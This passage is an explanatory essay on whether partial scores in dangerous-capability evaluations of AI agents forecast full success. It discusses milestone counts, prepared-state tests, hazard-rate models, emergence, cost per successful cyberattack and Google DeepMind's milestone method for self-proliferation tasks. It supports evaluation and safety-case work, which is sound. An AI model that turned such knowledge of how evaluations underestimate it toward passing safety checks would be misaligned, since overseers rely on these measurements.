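# Whether partial progress on hazardous tasks forecasts full success by AI models

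## What partial scores measure and what counts as a forecast

AI developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, in which an AI system attempts a task that would do serious harm outside a test, such as taking over a company's computer network. The system is usually an agent, meaning a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Most of these tasks take many consecutive steps, and often no agent finishes, so evaluators count the steps completed instead. They hope this count will show how close the models are to end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task in one run, from the intended start and without help. Any score that gives credit for less than the whole task is a partial score, and evaluators disagree about how well such scores can forecast what later models will do.

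### Why a zero is not enough

Two agents can both score zero on a whole task even if one fails at the first step in every run and the other always reaches the last step and fails there. The second agent is closer to finishing the task.

With more runs, an evaluator would eventually be able to tell the two agents apart, but this would take a lot of computation. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once, as Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. If the agent succeeds one time in a thousand, that is a thousand runs, and a single run of a long task can use tens of millions of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

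In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on ten capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. In preliminary runs, no agent captured the final flag on any task. When the researchers gave credit for checkpoints along the way, the scores of ten moderately priced models ranged from 5 to 35 percent.

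### Milestones, prepared states and subtasks

Evaluators give partial credit in three ways, which a harmless task can illustrate. Suppose an agent must download ten years of a town's rainfall readings from a weather office's website, compute the average for each month, and post a chart of the averages on a public web page.

The evaluator can start the agent with an empty folder, leave it alone, and check afterwards which milestones it passed, meaning checkpoints defined in advance on the way to the goal. Here the milestones are that the file is in the folder, the twelve averages are right, and the page loads. An agent that gets the averages right but never manages to publish scores two out of three. Counting milestones within a full run stays close to the real task, but it gives no evidence about steps the agent never reached. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*,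 a 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a cyber range (a simulated network built for practising attacks) that centres on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with the industrial part.

A prepared-state test avoids this by starting the agent at a given milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones. The evaluator puts a correct table of monthly averages in the folder, and the agent continues from there. Repeating this from each milestone gives a success rate for every step, and Google DeepMind's milestone method multiplies these rates to estimate success on the whole task. But an agent that did its own downloading may have left half-finished files and a long, confusing history, or made notes that help with the next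 step, and the prepared folder contains none of these. The approach therefore relies on an assumption the tests do not check, that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from any state the agent reaches in actual use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this the transport assumption.

A subtask is a part of the task that the evaluator poses and scores separately, often with a hint about what to do. For the rainfall chart, the evaluator might give the agent the file, tell it that −999 marks a missing reading, and ask for the March average. The agent then doesn't have to work out that it needs averages, notice the odd values, or remember what the averages are for. A good subtask score is therefore evidence that the agent has a skill, but only indirect evidence that it would use the skill at the right moment in a long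 run.

How far apart these measurements can lie is visible in an experiment by Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They asked coding agents to build a seven-stage analysis that turns video of fruit flies into a statistical result. When they posed the final stage alone, Anthropic's Claude Code agent solved it. In full runs, with written instructions for all seven stages, the same agent failed that stage three times out of three. The researchers then fed correct inputs into the final-stage code that the agent had written during those full runs, and two of the three versions passed. (This is close to a prepared-state test, though not identical, because the agent did not work afresh from the corrected inputs.)

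Bad inputs explained only part of the agents' worse performance in the full run. Agents also did worse there on several stages that the researchers scored independently of earlier ones. In two of these stages, nearly half of the files that agents submitted broke the required format, a mistake they did not make when they faced each stage alone. The agents had the skills but used them carelessly in a longer task, which a subtask score cannot measure.

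### Tracking today's models and forecasting later ones

People who say that partial scores "predict" success may mean that, among the models tested today, those with higher partial scores also finish the whole task more often. They may instead mean that a rise in partial scores now indicates when some later model will finish it.

In psychometrics, the science of mental testing, concurrent validity is agreement between a score and an outcome measured at about the same time, and predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome measured later. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies these terms to tests of AI agents, with performance in real deployment as the outcome to predict. Psychometricians have long warned against treating evidence of concurrent validity as a substitute for evidence of predictive validity, and the same mistake is easy to make with AI.

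In AISI's 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to finish. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. This order is what one would expect if partial scores track end-to-end success. But nobody could have predicted from the average of 16 alone whether the first complete run was a month or two years away.

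The concurrent evidence also has a gap when a forecast would be most useful. While every model scores zero on the whole task, the outcome does not vary, so nobody can check whether partial scores track it.

Evidence that partial scores forecast full success must show that earlier scores predict later results. One way to test a forecast is backtesting, in which the forecaster uses only the data available at some past date to predict the scores of models released afterwards, then compares the predictions with the actual scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their predictors were variables such as computing power, release date and general ability across benchmarks, so their work offers a procedure for studying whether partial progress forecasts full success more than an answer.

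### Early warning or false alarm

The argument for using partial scores as an early warning is that an agent can't finish a task until it can do every required step, and agents usually gain those abilities gradually. The number of steps completed should therefore rise before the first full success. The success rate on the whole task can stay near zero and then rise sharply, because the chances of success on the separate steps multiply. Højmark and colleagues note that slight improvements in an agent's error rate can produce dramatic gains on a long task, which look like a sudden new ability to anyone watching only the final result. ARC Evals (2024), the evaluation group now called METR, wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capabilities so that developers could forecast them and state how large a safety buffer remained.

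Sceptics reply that steps are not equally difficult. In the rainfall task, an agent might go from downloading the file half the time to always downloading it, and from calculating the averages unreliably to always getting them right, yet still fail at the web host's login page in every run. Its partial score would double while its chance of finishing stayed at zero. A bottleneck step is a required step whose success rate is so low that it largely determines the rate of end-to-end success. Gains on other steps are almost no help in predicting when agents will get past it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which many agents managed the early scouting, made most of their progress in the first 20 of at most 60 actions, and then got lost.

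Sceptics can also point to software engineering, where *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tests coding agents on a sequence of development stages in the same project. The best score was about 38 percent with partial credit, but about 13 percent when only stages completed in full counted, although agents did well on the same stages posed independently. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) likewise found that subtask scores were generally higher than whole-task scores across eight environments, because runs that never solve the task still earn partial credit.

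These gaps are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they look, because both camps expect partial scores to exceed full ones at any given moment. Partial progress is a false alarm only if later models fail to close the gap, and in *SWE-Milestone* newer model generations did clearly better than their predecessors. The two camps disagree about whether models get better at the hardest step gradually, in a way that shows up in the scores, and whether they improve in small enough increments for anyone to notice before full success. Even on a perfectly sequential task, partial scores would give no warning if one new model mastered the last five steps at once.

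### Four outcomes and lead time

To settle whether partial progress forecasts full success, we need cases in which evaluators measured both partial scores and end-to-end success over more than one generation of models. Each case has four possible outcomes, because partial scores may or may not point to full success, and full success may or may not follow.

| | End-to-end success within the stated period | No end-to-end success within the stated period |
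|---|---|---|
| Partial scores rose beforehand | Useful warning | False alarm |
| No informative rise beforehand | Missed warning | Correct quiet |

Without a stated period, no alarm could ever be counted as false, because a success ten years later would still confirm it. The rise must also be informative. Going from two milestones to three out of thirty, all of them easy, should not count as a warning just because a success followed. The milestones themselves can also cause missed warnings, because an agent that finds a route the evaluator did not foresee may finish the task while passing few of them.

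Lead time is the interval between the rise in partial scores and the first end-to-end success, measured in months or model releases. If scores climb in March and a model first finishes in September, two releases later, the lead time is six months or two releases. The two measures can differ because a model can improve without a new release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, after the version that AISI had tested earlier could not complete it. A developer who re-tests only when a new model comes out could miss such a jump. A warning is useful only if the lead time is longer than the time needed to act on it, for instance to build and test safeguards.

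Any such comparison also has to hold the token budget fixed, meaning the amount of text a model may read and write in one run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a single score hides how much computing the evaluator allowed. In AISI's network simulations, Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at the limit of 100 million tokens. A review of capability metrics by METR accepts a score at one fixed budget if scores have levelled off by that point, but finds it less useful if they are still climbing. An apparent jump between two models may therefore come from a larger budget, and a model that failed to finish a task may have run out of tokens.

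How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the cost of the precaution. In the standard model of such decisions, a warning is worth acting on when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the safeguards cost 1% of the harm they avert, a warning that comes true 5% of the time is well worth acting on.

### What rests on the answer

Developers can use partial scores in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the technique to the British nuclear industry of the 1960s. The simplest version for AI is the inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could not carry out the harmful act even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer would set capability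 red lines and present evidence that the model does not cross them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments, openly or implicitly.

Nobody can test the harmful act itself, so developers test proxy tasks, chosen because performance on them correlates with the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues count a set of proxy tasks as adequate only if a model's failure on them implies that the threat is not a concern. They also list ways this argument can fail, including commercial pressure to pick tasks the model does badly on and evaluators who fail to elicit the model's full abilities.

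A score of zero on the whole task is evidence only about the model tested, with the scaffold and budget it was given. People keep using a model for months after its evaluation, with better tools and more tokens than the evaluators gave it, while the developer trains the next one. Low partial scores seem to offer a safety margin against these changes, but they do so only if partial scores would rise before full success, and early enough to serve as a warning.

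Even for an unchanged model, a record of failing every test can support a much weaker claim than it seems to. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten prepared-state tests at each of a task's four milestones, and a developer who wants 97.5 percent confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most one in a hundred. The forty failures support that claim for up to 169 single-step attempts if every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

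## How success on steps adds up to success on the whole task

When a task consists of steps that an agent must pass in order, the agent finishes only if it passes every one. Write p₁ for the chance that it passes the first step, p₂ for the chance that it passes the second once it has passed the first, and so on up to the last step, n. Its chance of finishing is the product of these rates:

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

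Suppose an agent downloads the rainfall file in 90% of runs, gets the averages right in 80% of the runs in which it has the file, and publishes the chart in half of the runs in which the averages are right. It then finishes the task in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of runs. Each rate is conditional on success at every earlier step, so multiplying them gives the correct result whether or not the steps are independent. Multiplying can give the wrong result if an evaluator measures the rates outside a full run.

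### Equal steps, and one hard step

Take a task with 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulated company network, and an agent that has the same chance of passing each.

| Chance of passing each step | Steps passed in an average run | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72.5% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 1% takes the agent from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding, and an evaluator could anticipate this from the middle column. An average of 8.7 steps implies a success rate of 0.90 per step, which the evaluator can use to calculate how further improvement would affect the chance of full success.

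The gap between partial and full scores can be even wider than in *SWE-Milestone*. In *FACET* (2026), a study of agents working in a computer terminal, agents satisfied 89.4% of the individual checks but passed every check in only 20.9% of completed runs, though most of the failed runs came close.

The steps in a real task are rarely equally hard. Suppose an agent passes nine of a task's ten steps 95% of the time each, and the other step 1% of the time. Its average pass rate across the steps is high, at 85.6%, but it completes the whole task in only 0.63% of runs. Even if it always passed the nine easy steps, it would complete only 1% of runs, because it would still fail the hard step in the other 99%.

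The bottleneck step's position in the sequence doesn't affect the chance of finishing, but it does affect the milestone count. Runs pass an average of 7.0 steps if the bottleneck comes last and 0.08 if it comes first. The table shows how each score changes when the agent improves in one of two ways.

| | Average of the ten rates | Steps passed, bottleneck last | Steps passed, bottleneck first | Runs that finish |
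|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.856 | 7.0 | 0.08 | 0.63% |
| Nine easy steps rise to 0.99 | 0.892 | 8.6 | 0.10 | 0.91% |
| Bottleneck rises to 0.5 | 0.905 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 31.5% |

The average of the ten rates barely distinguishes the two improvements. When the bottleneck is the last step, the milestone count is misleading. It rises by about 1.5 steps when the agent improves in ways that hardly help it finish, but by only 0.3 when the agent goes from almost never finishing to finishing nearly one run in three. When the bottleneck is the first step, the count stays near zero until the agent improves at that step, and then rises together with full success, so it gives no early warning. An evaluator therefore needs to know which step is the bottleneck to forecast anything from a milestone count.

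An early obstacle can also leave a later skill untested, as in AISI's "Cooling Tower". In a security task described in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), checkpoints showed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly failed before the stage where it would reuse what it had obtained earlier in the run, which had made it seem poor at reuse.

### Steps measured separately

If an agent passes each of ten steps in 90% of trials when an evaluator poses them one at a time, its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from zero to 90%. Multiplying the ten pass rates gives 35%, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If the failures all share a cause, such as a misreading of the goal that spoils the same tenth of runs at every step, the agent would finish 90% of full runs. If each step instead failed in a different tenth of the runs, every run would contain one failure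 and the agent would never finish.

A bottleneck narrows this range. If the agent passes one step only 1% of the time, it can't complete the whole task more than 1% of the time, however its failures are correlated. Correlation between failures therefore matters most when an agent is fairly good at every step, which is also when a forecast of imminent success would matter most.

The way an evaluator presents a step can also change the rate. Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *ChainWorld*, joined existing desktop-computer tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks. They gave four agents each chain both all at once and one task at a time, with the same total number of actions allowed. Three of the four agents finished more chains when they saw one task at a time. No agent finished more than 31% of the chains either way.

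### Recovery from errors

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that a failed step ends the run, but agents often notice and repair mistakes. If an agent passes a step on the first try with probability p and repairs a failure with probability r, its effective success rate on that step is p + (1 − p)r. When p and r are both 0.9, the effective rate is 0.99, and repair raises the agent's success rate on the 32-step task from 3.4% to 72.5%. Milestone counts from full runs would reflect this improvement, but subtask scores based only on the agent's first answer would not.

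In *Imaging-101* (2026), a set of programming tasks in scientific imaging, Claude Opus 4.6 failed a separate test of the program's component functions on 44 tasks. Multiplying subtask scores would have predicted no successes on those tasks, but the model solved 11 of them end to end, because it could recover from mistakes using the error messages and bad output it saw during the full run. The numbers are small, but they show that subtask scores can underestimate success on the whole task as well as overestimate it.

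Recovering from only some errors may not be enough to complete a task. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 56.8% of the later errors in a run, and from 76.0% when an earlier error had been of the same type. Runs with complete recovery succeeded more often, but runs with partial recovery did about as well as runs with none, as expected if any remaining error can make the task fail.

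In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The decisive fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents saw something before the failure that contradicted the mistaken belief, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, its results don't show how often agents recover. They do suggest that partial scores can mislead, because the failure typically became visible two-thirds of a run after the fault, and an agent could keep reaching milestones during that time even though the run was already going to fail.

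### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

An agent that finishes a task with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of finishing it at least once in k independent attempts. Evaluators call this pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) contrasts it with passᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A user who wants a dependable assistant cares about passᵏ, while someone trying to break into a network cares about pass@k, because they can try again after a failure. For the ten-step task with a 0.63% success rate, a hundred attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success.

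That figure assumes that attempts are independent. An agent that fails for the same reason every time gains little from trying again. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs contained only successes or only failures. If the runs had been independent, that share would have been about 60%. The simple product also doesn't account for agents that keep their progress between attempts or find a route that skips the bottleneck.

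Repeated attempts cost money, and for some attackers the cost may be the only remaining barrier. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, gives two examples from its own challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
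|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Irregular considers such challenges practically solved because many criminals could afford these sums. The measure suits attackers who go after many targets and lose nothing by failing. It is much less suitable for an attack on one well-guarded system, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and permanently close the route.

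Cost also complicates forecasting, because it can fall without any change in partial scores. If the price of a run falls a hundredfold, an attack that used to cost $100,000 costs $1,000. For a task that no run has solved, Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent runs all fail, one can rule out success rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The expected cost per success is then probably at least a third of what the evaluator spent, or about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs.

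Unlike a new attempt, a larger token budget raises the success rates of individual steps, because it lets the agent explore and retry within a run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As the budget grew, the expected cost per success first fell and then rose, because the extra tokens increasingly went to runs that would fail anyway. AISI notes that the pattern in these cyber tasks may not hold for all software engineering.

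### Why the best run can say more than the average

In the earlier ten-step task with its bottleneck at the start, the average run passes 0.08 steps, which looks like no ability at all. But in a hundred runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets past the bottleneck, and a run that does so passes about eight steps on average. Such a run would show that the agent can already do most of the task and that one step is blocking it.

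If the bottleneck comes last, the best of just five runs will almost always reach step nine. When the best runs all stop at the same step, the evaluator knows where the obstacle is, which an average of 7.0 doesn't show. The best result tends to improve with more runs even if the agent stays the same, so comparing models this way is fair only if each had the same number of attempts.

### The half-life model

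For many tasks, nobody has a list of the steps. Toby Ord (2025) used task length as a substitute in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long humans needed for each. For each agent, it estimated a 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysts call this chance a hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon T is the agent's half-life:

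P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. The horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord judged close enough to the predicted third given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many required steps and that agents were poor at recovering from failures.

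In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes over the task. The probability of success on a task of length t becomes 0.5^((t/T)^k), where T is the 50% horizon. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

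This change matters a great deal for early warning. Suppose that 50% horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, and that a hazardous task is now eight times as long as the best agent's horizon. The two versions of the model then give these success rates in the run-up to 50%:

| Months until the agent succeeds half the time | Task length ÷ 50% horizon | Success rate, constant hazard | Success rate, k = 0.6 |
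|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 14 | 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 7 | 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who makes ten runs 21 months before the agent succeeds half the time has a 4% chance of seeing a success if the hazard is constant, and a 61% chance if k is 0.6. With a constant hazard, the evaluator should therefore expect all ten runs to fail.

Unfortunately METR's curves can't show which version is right, as Zhao proves. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Among long tasks, the successes come mostly from the easier kind, so the combined curve flattens out even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. (Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

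Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks should be as hard as succeeding once at two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour is easier than the first, so two successes at one hour should be harder than one at two hours. Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard in METR's data. For the leading models, two successes were typically as hard as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the hazard rises. It may also mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time, or that repeated runs fail for shared reasons. METR's data don't show which explanation is correct.

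A more basic limitation is that these curves describe the average over many tasks of a given length, so they may not fit a particular hazardous task. They may give a reasonable first guess when nothing else is known about the task, but agents can keep failing at a task with a bottleneck long after its length suggests they should succeed.

### Long runs of easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied step accuracy directly. If an agent has a constant accuracy p on each step and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

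H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point on a short test multiplies the feasible length by ten. An agent could therefore still be improving substantially on long tasks when its scores on short tests level off near 100%.

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task whose only difficulty was its length. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of them, answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly if it got about 95.5% of turns right.

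Accuracy was therefore falling as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when their history contained more mistakes. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

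If a model repeats its own mistakes, a prepared-state test will overstate how well it does on later steps in a real run. The finding about reasoning models suggests this bias is smaller for current agents, at least on simple arithmetic. But the steps in this experiment were all alike, so the results don't show how an agent comes to pass a step it has never passed before.

### Smooth scores and sudden jumps

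Researchers were asking whether partial credit makes progress predictable before today's agents existed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must write a sum with L digits, and its chance p of getting each digit right rises smoothly with its size. The chance that the whole answer is right is about pᴸ, which stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the expected number of wrong digits, L(1 − p), falls gradually. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number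 of corrections needed, the jump disappeared. On a larger test, the smaller models had a low but measurable rate of fully correct answers. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

This argument shows how full success can jump without a jump in skill, which gives forecasters a reason to track a smoother score. However, pᴸ assumes that every step has the same chance of success, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the digits aren't independent. They also say that models may have other abilities that do emerge suddenly. For a hazardous task, people care about the all-or-nothing result, so a smooth score is useful only if it can be converted into a forecast of that result.

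Later work shows that the conversion often fails. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. As models grew, the number of corrections their answers needed fell at first and then levelled off, but the rate of exactly correct answers jumped. Someone relying on the number of corrections, the smoother score, would have expected a plateau. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams jumped once a model's training error fell below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores.

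Some of the researchers who had called emergence a mirage then studied why forecasting remained so difficult. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely results on multiple-choice questions follow the computing power used in training. On a set of science questions, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. Once they compared the correct answer with the wrong options, as any multiple-choice score must, only 40% of the questions passed that mark, and using a continuous score did not restore the correlation. The result also depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers, which the log-probability of the correct answer leaves out. A milestone count has the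 same weakness if it leaves out the step that decides the outcome.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured small models' success rates directly instead of using substitute scores. They had the models attempt each problem until one answer passed, up to about 100,000 times. This let them measure rates near one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. From these rates they predicted a larger model's programming score with a deviation of 0.05%. On some other tasks success rose faster than their standard curve allowed, so the method doesn't guarantee a good forecast. It is also hard to apply to agents. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so detecting a success rate of one in 100,000 would cost about a million dollars for a single task.

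## Google DeepMind's milestone method and the tests of it

Running a long task a hundred thousand times costs too much, but an evaluator can estimate a very low success rate more cheaply by testing the parts of the task and multiplying their success rates. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a procedure in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They used it to study self-proliferation, an agent's ability to start goal-directed agents on other machines and acquire the computing power and other resources to keep them running. Their tasks include installing a Bitcoin wallet, which is the easiest, and setting up an openly available language model on a cloud server.

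### From ten runs per milestone to one estimate

The evaluator first tries full runs. If the agent sometimes finishes, the estimate is the share of runs in which it does. If it never finishes, the evaluator splits the task into milestones that must be completed in a fixed order, gives the agent ten runs at each, and multiplies the success rates. Runs at later milestones start from a prepared state, in which a human-written solution replaces the agent's own earlier work. The three milestones in the Bitcoin wallet task are downloading the software, creating a wallet and generating an address.

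If the agent fails all ten runs at some milestone, the product of the rates is zero, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from ten runs. Phuong and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate of that milestone's success rate is 1 in 12. They also reported an upper bound that the whole-task success rate has a 97.5% probability of falling below.

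On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty runs. The upper bound on each model's success rate was below 1 in 2,700, according to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. If an agent had failed forty runs of an undivided task, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 8.6%, more than 200 times higher.

The difference comes from the assumption that the four success rates are unrelated. Before any runs, the calculation gives an undivided task an average success rate of one in two, but a four-milestone task only one in sixteen. This is reasonable if the task requires four separate achievements. But it also means that if an evaluator cuts a task into more milestones, the bound will be lower for the same number of failures, even if some of the cuts are artificial.

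### What splitting the task saves

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each in 1 of 20 tries, so that it finishes 1 run in 400. If an evaluator does 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance that all of them fail. About 95 of the 100 runs fail at the first milestone and provide no evidence about the second. With about the same effort, the evaluator could do 100 runs at each milestone, because each milestone is half the task. The agent would then pass each milestone about five times, and the chance of seeing no successes on at least one of them would be about 1%.

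Milestones reduce the variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment, by a factor of about 9.5. The typical error falls from 0.5 percentage points, twice the true success rate, to 0.16. Further milestones help less and less. If the evaluator divides the same task into equally hard parts, the variance falls by a factor of about 27 with four milestones, 43 with eight and 53 with sixteen.

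These figures assume that a failed full run uses as many resources as a completed one. If the evaluator can stop a full run as soon as the agent fails a milestone, full runs use fewer resources and the advantage of two milestones falls to a factor of about five, which is still large. Højmark and colleagues also prove that splitting a task into necessary milestones never increases the variance.

Physicists were already using the statistical idea behind the milestone method around 1951 to estimate how many particles pass through a material, and reliability engineers use a version called subset simulation to estimate the chance of rare failures. In subset simulation, the later stages start from a sample of states that the system could have reached. Phuong and colleagues instead used a single human-written solution. This is simpler, but the solution may not resemble anything the agent would have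 produced.

### A test against measured success rates

An estimate with low variance comes out similar each time, but it can still be consistently wrong. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to ten harmless tasks that agents finished often enough to measure the true success rate. They chose coding, terminal, logic and mathematics tasks in which each step depended on the one before. They ran each task 100 times in full and 100 times at each milestone, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on some easier tasks. Where they could, they started later milestones from states the agent had reached in its own successful runs.

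They then graded the full runs under two rules. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer for every milestone in the right order. Under the other, only the final answer had to be right. The table gives all results in percent, with the upper end of the 97.5% interval in brackets.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Actual success, every milestone enforced | Actual success, final answer only |
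|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a program twice | 0.1 (0.3) | 1 | 3 |
| Debugging a script | 36 (45) | 30 | 40 |
| Running to the Moon at marathon pace | 18 (23) | 20 | 25 |
| Number sequence | 67 (75) | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32 (40) | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39 (48) | 46 | 79 |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 77 (84) | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 25 (33) | 27 | 29 |
| Volume of a gas | 56 (65) | 58 | 91 |
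| Repeated doubling | 95 (97) | 96 | 96 |

With every milestone enforced, the estimates were good. They averaged 44%, against an actual success rate of 46%, and the actual rate fell outside the estimated interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the actual rate averaged 58% and was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks.

The count of seven misses slightly overstates the problem. On two of those tasks, the true rate was less than two percentage points above the interval, and the true rates are uncertain by about four points because each comes from 100 runs. This uncertainty is less likely to explain the other five misses. On the scavenger hunt, the agent succeeded twice as often as the method estimated.

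A bigger limitation is that the method is meant for tasks that agents almost never finish, and only one of the ten tasks fit that description. On the other nine, the agent gave the right final answer in at least a quarter of runs. On the one it rarely finished, which involved editing a program twice, the estimated success rate was 0.1%, but the agent succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, about thirty times the estimate. Three successes on one task can't establish how large the error usually is for rare events, but an error of that size would matter a great deal in a safety argument.

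### Why the estimates come out too low

Multiplying milestone rates estimates only the chance that an agent finishes by the planned route, so it leaves out the chance that the agent finishes some other way. Most tasks allow more than one route, but on a task with only one, such as the Bitcoin wallet task, this omission matters little. It is hard to see how anyone could generate an address before creating the wallet.

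Sometimes the agent can do the steps in another order. In the "Build product" task from Phuong and colleagues, one milestone is signing up for an online data service and the next is installing web software, but an agent could install the software first. Similarly, a programmer who has to fix several bugs can usually start with any of them.

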